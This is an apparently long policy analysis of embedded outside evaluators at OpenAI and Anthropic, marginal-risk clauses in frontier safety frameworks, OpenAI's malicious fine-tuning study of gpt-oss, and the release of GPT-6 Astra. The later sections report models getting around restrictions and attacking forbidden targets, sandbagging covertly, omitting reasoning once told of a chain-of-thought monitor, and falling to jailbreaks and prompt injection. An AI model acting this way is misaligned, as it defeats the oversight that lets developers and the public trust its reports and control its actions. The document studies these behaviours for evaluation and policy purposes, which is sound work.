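Apollo Research has the broadest agreement. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. The questions are whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Together, they cover much of the period before a model's release, which a test of the final version would not.

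OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

Apollo can publish what it learns in those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo might be able to verify this from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

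METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying and can look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges that the study is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a further study of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). This matters for the SAG's work because a reassuring result means little if the test is bad at detecting deception.

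Transluce and OpenAI also intend to run a second study, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would have access to more models and to information on how test results inform release decisions, which makes this the planned study most relevant to the SAG. It might show whether a bad alignment result has ever delayed a launch, or whether staff usually find a reason to discount such results. The study is still only an intention, however, and the "information" could range from a description of the process to records of actual decisions.

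Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to outside review, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, though he welcomes the extra interpretability research. Finding a fault during training may do more for safety than publishing a report about it later, but it gives the public less reason to trust what OpenAI says about itself.

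### Is this the access Altman promised?

OpenAI's critics say the November agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to speak to employees. She also objected that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

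Both limits could hide important evidence. Staff might say in a formal report that a test was adequate while complaining on Slack that they had no time to do it properly. An assessor who could read those messages would know what to ask about. Employees can also point out problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for, which is harder if the company picks the employees.

If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the agreement also requires Apollo to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person. An engineer who thought her manager was hiding a bad result would probably hesitate to raise it under this rule. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were among those who said the company was retreating from Altman's promise.

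Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects more generally to OpenAI's control over the arrangements. OpenAI agreed different terms with each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

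OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they can use an existing process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

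OpenAI also has a legitimate worry about trade secrets. METR, for example, has staff working inside Anthropic, and AI companies fear that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. This is a decent reason to restrict some technical details, but a weaker one for limiting conversations about whether a safety test was done properly.

The agreements are useful, and Apollo's four months with a team of six is a big improvement on a six-day visit. But they give outsiders far less access than an employee has, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presents the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Under that accord, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, which is a much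 easier standard to meet than Altman's promise.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has come considerably closer to giving outside experts the access its employees have. On 15 October it announced that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, except for the excluded categories of information, employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Unlike Apollo's researchers at OpenAI, METR's therefore don't depend on a list of approved contacts.

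METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. If Anthropic removed the main evidence for a criticism, METR could still tell readers that it objected.

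These terms came out of a negotiation. A Reuters report carried by NDTV says that Anthropic and OpenAI earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

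Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the evaluators seem more independent than they are, because Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, while a bank does not choose its examiners. The small number of evaluators is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His concern is reasonable, but six people with good access can still find serious problems if they choose carefully where to look.

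Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. When it announced the Accenture partnership in September, it said embedded evaluators could verify whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the details were still being worked out and that the two companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. Accenture may well be thorough, but as a partner in a venture of that size, it may find it awkward to report that Anthropic has broken a commitment.

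## Should risk from other companies' models change the standard?

A company's safeguards can prevent less harm when a rival is careless, so it makes sense for OpenAI's SAG to look at what other developers have released. It is much less clear that a rival's carelessness justifies lowering those safeguards. If every developer lowered its safeguards for this reason, total risk could keep rising while each release looked almost harmless.

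### How a rival's release changes the numbers

In the earlier invented example, 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon. One succeeds without AI, and three succeed with unrestricted help from OpenAI's model. Suppose a rival has already released a slightly weaker model with no safeguards, which raises the number of successes to 2.5. OpenAI's model would then add 0.5 successes a year without safeguards, or 0.05 with safeguards that let 10% of requests through.

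Those safeguards would have prevented 1.8 successes a year without the rival, but now they prevent only 0.45, because most of the people they stop can use the rival's model instead. OpenAI still pays for the same monitoring and turns away the same vaccine researchers, so a safeguard that was clearly worth having could become harder to justify.

The SAG often has little public evidence to review about rivals' safeguards. A rival might announce that it has a biology filter without publishing how often the filter fails. OpenAI can download an open-weight model and test it thoroughly, but it can only probe a hosted model from outside.

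The type of release also affects how long the baseline stays high. The owner of a hosted model could fix its safeguards next week, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Now suppose that four companies release unrestricted models one after another, each a little better than the last.

| Release | Total successes a year | Added to the previous total | Added if this were the only AI model |
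|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | |
| First company | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second company | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third company | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth company | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

If each company allowed itself a marginal risk of 0.5, all four would approve their releases, and the number of successful attacks would triple. The fourth company's model is four times as dangerous as the first's when judged alone, but its marginal risk is no higher because three careless companies released theirs first.

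### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It may do so only if:

- it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
- it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
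- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI can adjust its requirements only in the area where the rival has crossed a threshold. A rival's careless release of a hacking model would not justify weaker protections against biological weapons. OpenAI also cannot argue that its own model is no longer High in biology, because the 2021 baseline for that threshold stays fixed.

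The duty to announce the change is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met it. The others depend heavily on OpenAI's judgement. In the example with the rival, letting 50% of requests through instead of 10% would raise the total from 2.55 successes a year to 2.75. That increase equals the entire risk that the 90% safeguard would leave if there were no rival, but OpenAI does not say whether it would count as "meaningful".

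OpenAI says it requires itself to stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The requirement stops OpenAI from matching or falling below the worst developer's standard, but if that developer has no safeguards, OpenAI could let 90% of dangerous requests through and still be more protective. If every other company adopted the same clause, they could all move towards the worst developer's standard without reaching it. The limit on overall risk would have to prevent this, but it is the vaguest of the conditions.

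OpenAI also doesn't say whether it would restore its safeguards if the rival improved. A company could reasonably relax a filter because of a rival's mistake and then leave it relaxed for years after the rival fixed the mistake.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, was among those who responded. OpenAI stressed in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would "first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed".

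#### Has OpenAI used the clause?

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked this adjustment by the end of November 2026. It would have had to announce doing so, and its 2026 announcements described tighter safeguards rather than looser ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, described stronger monitoring and security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was applying tougher safeguards than before to the later stages of training. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September, it also required stronger safeguards for the model.

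The rewrite of the framework could still change or remove the clause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Axios that the company felt strong urgency to prepare for similar developments elsewhere, according to Free Press Journal. If other developers reach Astra's level with weaker protections, OpenAI will have its first obvious chance to use the clause.

But a rival's model can influence a decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke its provision for lowering safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) ordinarily considers baseline risk, and the conditions on lowering safeguards don't apply when it does. The SAG could decide that a mediocre filter "sufficiently minimizes" the risk partly because a rival has no filter, and OpenAI could say that its requirements had not changed. Outsiders would learn of this reasoning only if OpenAI included it in its published reasons for the launch.

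### The release of gpt-oss

The best-documented case of OpenAI comparing its model with other developers' models is gpt-oss. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the second of which is small enough to run on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain these models to stop refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. The filters, monitoring and account bans OpenAI had relied on for ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier would not protect copies running on other people's computers. The release decision therefore depended mostly on what the model could do in the worst case.

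The standard version of gpt-oss-120b was below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High capability in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI then asked whether attackers could train the model to reach that level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

#### Making the model as dangerous as possible

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to answer both questions by fine-tuning the model as an attacker might, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from High and extra training was unlikely to change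 that.

They first used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss to stop refusing, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it still did about as well on general tests. This is good evidence that refusal training provides almost no protection against a competent attacker who has the weights.

For biology, the researchers then trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it specialist data. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

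For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

#### What the tests found

The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge and did worse on the other internal tests. o3 scored higher on that test too in the model card, which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model was good at answering written questions about biological threats but worse than human experts at fixing faulty protocols.

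One of these tests was new. Scientists wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, then added realistic errors. The procedures were not available online, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Every model scored below 36.4%, the threshold that OpenAI had set from the scores of 12 experts with PhDs.

In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not improve its results, and web searches rarely provided useful information. The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges. No model completed an attack on any of the practice networks without help.

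Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while searching a copy of open-source code, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

#### A baseline that moved during the review

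To estimate marginal risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from Chinese developers. It began with DeepSeek R1-0528. Partway through the review, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models in biology, but its lead was small. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on published laboratory protocols. Its clearest lead was on the new test of unpublished protocols. On most tests, an existing open model did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss without web access.

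SecureBio, whose testing ended before the two newer models came out, found a somewhat larger difference. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek with web access, and about the same as o3. OpenAI used the newer models to argue that this lead had since mostly disappeared.

That is legitimate, because attackers could download the newer models. But the result of a marginal comparison depends heavily on timing. OpenAI's model became less of an advance even though its capabilities stayed the same. If another company had then included gpt-oss in its baseline, it could have justified releasing a slightly more capable model in the same way.

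The comparison probably overstated the difference in one respect, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rivals' models, and an attacker who did could make them more dangerous than the results suggest. But test scores do not measure how easy a model is to run or retrain, and an attacker might prefer gpt-oss for those reasons. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not substantially advance the frontier.

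#### The reviewers and the SAG

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the data and methods, and an hour to question the researchers. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to the researchers and the SAG. This is a rare public example of outside advice reaching the SAG.

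The review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public post. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. For instance, it added training data on faulty protocols and created the test based on unpublished procedures. Both changes could have revealed a danger that the original method missed, so the review did more than improve the paper's wording.

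OpenAI explained why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and choose the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain. Another was to stop using a test of published protocols when deciding whether a model was High, because the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because removing it would have left a major gap.

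The SAG concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with OpenAI's best training methods. This finding concerned the model's absolute capability. The comparison with other open models gave OpenAI another reason to release gpt-oss, but the SAG did not have to justify releasing a High model by pointing to equally risky rivals. The case therefore supports using both tests together, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the two gave conflicting results.

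The release looks reasonable on this evidence, though the margin may have been narrow. OpenAI had just treated ChatGPT agent as High and had described its earlier models as close to the threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly as capable in biology as one of those earlier models, and OpenAI could not undo the release if better training methods appeared later. Wallace and colleagues warned that their data were limited and that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical without any obvious jump. They therefore wanted developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

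### How other frameworks deal with competitors

Anthropic's policy has included an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" since version 3.0, and the appendix remains in version 3.4. Under it, Anthropic's duty to delay a dangerous model depends mainly on whether the company has a significant lead. A strong competitor close behind could therefore free Anthropic from that duty, even if Anthropic's own model was no safer.

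Anthropic argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers match them, as GovAI explains. Otherwise Anthropic could fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

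The employee who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause even if other developers did not, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

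A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise from the start, and that the change from an unconditional one is massive. The commenter's argument is stronger, because a company faces much milder consequences for using an exception already in its policy than for breaking a promise and having to rewrite it in public.

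Anthropic has one protection that OpenAI lacks. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on low marginal risk, while OpenAI does not require board approval to lower safeguards in response to a rival.

Google DeepMind can take other public models into account when it assesses misuse. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This caveat was broader than OpenAI's clause because Google DeepMind set no conditions for using it.

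In its February 2025 framework, Meta made the comparison part of its highest threshold, which applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another available model already enabled that scenario, Meta could argue that its own had not crossed the threshold. A rival's release could therefore have a larger effect at Meta than at OpenAI, which would still classify its own model as High and require some safeguards.

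The EU code of practice uses a different kind of comparison, which lets a developer skip some work, such as bringing in independent evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must know enough about the reference model and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A reckless rival's model would not qualify, so a developer can't use another company's dangerous release to justify skipping this work.

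OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with that code. The section on accepting residual risk covers the scale and probability of harm, OpenAI's safeguards and a safety margin, but does not mention competitors.

| Framework | What another developer's model can change | Main protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | The safeguards required | Public announcement, and safeguards stronger than the rival's |
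| Anthropic, version 3 | Whether Anthropic must delay, and the case for accepting a risk | Approval by the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The estimate of added harm from misuse | Approval by an unnamed governance function |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model crosses the highest threshold | The model must not "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
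| EU code of practice | How much testing the developer must do | The other model must itself be acceptably safe |

### The case for judging only the added risk

A company controls only its own releases, so it seems sensible for it to ask what difference they make. If an unrestricted rival already raises the number of successful attacks to 2.5, OpenAI cannot bring the total back to 1 by withholding its own model. It can prevent only the 0.05 or 0.5 attacks that its model would add, and it should weigh that against the benefits of release, such as helping researchers develop treatments.

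Strict safeguards could make things slightly worse. Suppose OpenAI refuses so many biology questions that thousands of legitimate laboratories switch to the rival. The rival gets their money and has little reason to add safeguards of its own. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument about pausing, and adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

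One problem with this argument is that two companies can each use it to justify a release by pointing to the other's. Suppose both are about to release equally capable, unrestricted models, either of which would raise the number of successful attacks from 1 to 3 a year. Each company can correctly say that if it withheld its model, attackers would use the other one. Each release then has a marginal risk of zero, but together they cause two extra successful attacks a year. The companies therefore also need to consider what would happen if both withheld their models.

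A company's release can also affect what its rivals do. If OpenAI drops a biology filter because a small developer never had one, Google DeepMind may find it harder to justify keeping its own. OpenAI's estimate of its marginal risk would then leave out much of the harm, because it treats other companies' behaviour as fixed.

Marginal reasoning is also a better argument for releasing a model than for removing its safeguards. In the example with the rival, releasing the model with safeguards adds 0.05 successes a year, while releasing it without them adds 0.5. If the safeguards are cheap and block few legitimate users, they are worth keeping even after the baseline has risen.

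### The case for an absolute limit

An attack does the same harm regardless of which company's model contributed the last small increase in risk. If a total of three successes a year is unacceptable, a rule has failed if it lets four companies raise the total that far by adding 0.5 each. A developer also cannot relax an absolute limit by pointing to the worst model on the market.

However, one company's absolute limit does not control the total. Suppose OpenAI decides not to release any model once the total exceeds 2. If the rival has already raised it to 2.5, withholding an OpenAI model with good safeguards would prevent only 0.05 successes. The rule also penalizes the last developer ready to release a model, which might be the most careful one in the industry.

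A company could avoid that unfairness by judging each model as if it were the only one available. With a limit of 0.5 added successes, the first company in the table could release its model without safeguards. The second would have to stop half of the dangerous requests, the third two thirds and the fourth three quarters. Each company's requirements would depend on its own model, so a rival's carelessness would not weaken them.

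This still would not keep the total increase below 0.5, because an attacker could ask all four models and use the best help he received. If the models' safeguards failed independently, the total would be 2.25 successes a year. That is much better than 3, but still an increase of 1.25, even though every company met its limit. No company's advisory group can restrict what the others release, so only a regulator or an agreement among the companies could limit the total.

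In the meantime, the SAG would do better to judge safeguards as though OpenAI's model were the only one available. It could still use information about rivals to reconsider a restriction that blocks many legitimate users and prevents very little harm. If OpenAI relaxed that restriction, it should name the rival, have an outside evaluator confirm the comparison, and set a date to review the decision.

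## What happened when a model reached the highest risk level?

OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, to its first customers on 3 September 2026, 27 days after saying it could not rule out Critical cyber capability and two days after confirming the rating. The SAG made a recommendation before the launch, but OpenAI has published very little about the group's reasoning.

### From the first warning to the launch

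When OpenAI issued its warning on 7 August, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Work that already met the requirements could continue. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, and said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

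Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first, which makes sense because staff needed that work to judge whether the rest could resume. The precautions required a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much as the activity being monitored.

In a post on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. A new round of red-teaming was still under way. The system card, which has most of the test results, came out on launch day, so the public could not examine the evidence on safeguards before OpenAI made its decision.

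OpenAI gave customers access in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that access went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's programme for vetted cybersecurity users. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

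Releasing a model in stages lets a company find problems while few people are using it. A first stage of only a few days might be long enough to notice a broken filter, but probably not to catch an attacker who spreads the work over several weeks.

### The evidence for a Critical rating

In ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. This was its most impressive score but one of the least informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it remembered.

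OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. Other tests also showed a large improvement.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs function without their source code, with four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
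| Sandbox Bench | Break software components similar to ones in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI's experts also ran trials that were much closer to the definition of Critical. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard research tools and the goal of breaking in. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer.

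The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

These trials are strong evidence because Astra completed attacks on two hardened targets, while Sol had been unable to complete any. The only human expertise Astra received was the initial set-up and the request to try the official browser.

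The security firm Irregular ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench and got more mixed results. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The first condition for Critical requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI describes complete successes against only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have used this gap to justify keeping the model at High. It chose the stricter rating, which was probably right, since tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do and a well-funded attacker could run the model for far longer than 41 hours.

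### Which safeguards did OpenAI require?

OpenAI considered two routes to severe harm. A malicious user could get Astra to develop exploits or carry out an attack, or Astra could take a harmful action that nobody asked for. The company examined three catastrophic scenarios in particular: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences.

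OpenAI guarded against malicious users by training Astra to refuse more reliably and keeping the filters it had introduced with GPT-5.6. It also trained stricter refusals that it can switch on for accounts that look risky. For instance, Astra might help an ordinary customer check whether a flaw is real, but would refuse to do so for someone whose account had already raised several alarms.

OpenAI relied mainly on alignment training to guard against unauthorised actions, with a new monitor as backup. The monitor reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If it detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the task. Astra models also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI staff could use them widely as coding agents.

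Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that false alarms from these measures could interrupt legitimate customers' long tasks and even work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface would stop.

### How well did they resist attack?

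Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks and Sol refused 59%, but that gap probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI generated the prompts with programs instructed to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. The 91.5% itself is more credible because half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. Still, about one prompt in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, before any filter could block the answer.

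Tests of the whole system were more reassuring. None of the old cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI retried led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench. Four private red-teaming firms could see which layer had blocked their attempts, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Those criteria required a jailbreak to get prohibited help from the model without making the model much worse at the task.

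OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. Its testers had an advantage over ordinary attackers because they could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks but was still testing those protections at launch. These findings are a good reason to expect that more jailbreaks exist, and OpenAI considers it likely that some always will.

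Attackers can also hijack someone else's agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Astra is much more resistant, but a criminal could plant the same hidden instructions where thousands of agents would read them.

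#### Vetted users

OpenAI relaxes the safeguards for some customers. Daybreak Blue is a level of access for approved defenders, who often need to build a working attack to find out whether a flaw matters. The table shows how often Astra completed such work.

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Create a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Carry out authorised attacks to test a system | 7.4% | 76.9% |

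The first column is good evidence that the ordinary product gives little direct help with exploits. The second shows that the model still has the ability and that OpenAI depends heavily on choosing the right users. If a criminal took over an approved defender's account, the refusals that protect the ordinary product would mostly not apply. OpenAI requires extra account security for this reason, and the filters still block the most dangerous work. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

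The difference between the columns also matters for interpreting the capability results. OpenAI notes that the ExploitBench scores it published on 1 September reflect Daybreak Blue access. Someone with an ordinary subscription could not get the same performance without defeating the safeguards.

### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

Astra did much better than Sol on tests of whether it would respect restrictions. In one test, OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking puzzles and left an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding test system. Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did.

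OpenAI designed this test after the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a similar exercise. The company cautions that two planted targets provide only limited evidence about other situations. In a test with milder obstacles, such as an "access denied" message, Astra still tried to get around the restriction 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol.

OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But OpenAI based these flags on the models' chains of thought. It found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, so some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less. The test with the forbidden target is more convincing because it measures what the models did.

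Astra also seemed to recognise tests more often. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.56% for Sol and 0.75% in the original work.

#### Could Astra hide what it was doing?

OpenAI tested the monitoring of Astra by instructing the model to attack a forbidden target. When researchers did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When they told Astra about that monitor, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer. In some of the successful attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning. A second monitor that also had access to Astra's actions caught every attack, so the problem mostly affects monitors that rely on reasoning alone.

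Sandbagging was harder to detect. OpenAI told the models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. The monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of Sol's. It caught none of Astra's on a coding test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

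This makes the reassuring parts of the capability assessment less certain. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and below High in self-improvement, partly because it scored below the warning lines on certain tests. A model that deliberately underperformed could get the same scores. OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra did so without instructions, so this is a reason to trust the tests slightly less, but not a reason to think the ratings were wrong.

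The UK AI Security Institute found similar warning signs in two abilities that could help a model hide its plans. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol could do the same only for problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

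The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it ran out of time to test Astra working as an agent. It also noted that the maths result might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems before. Its findings show that Astra has abilities that could weaken one safeguard, but not how often the released product, whose monitors also see its actions, would misbehave without being caught.

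The monitor in the released product runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so an agent could delete a database before the monitor reacted. For some requests from developers, OpenAI cannot connect the steps of a task or pause the task automatically. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss misaligned behaviour, so it treats alignment as the main protection.

### What did the SAG conclude?

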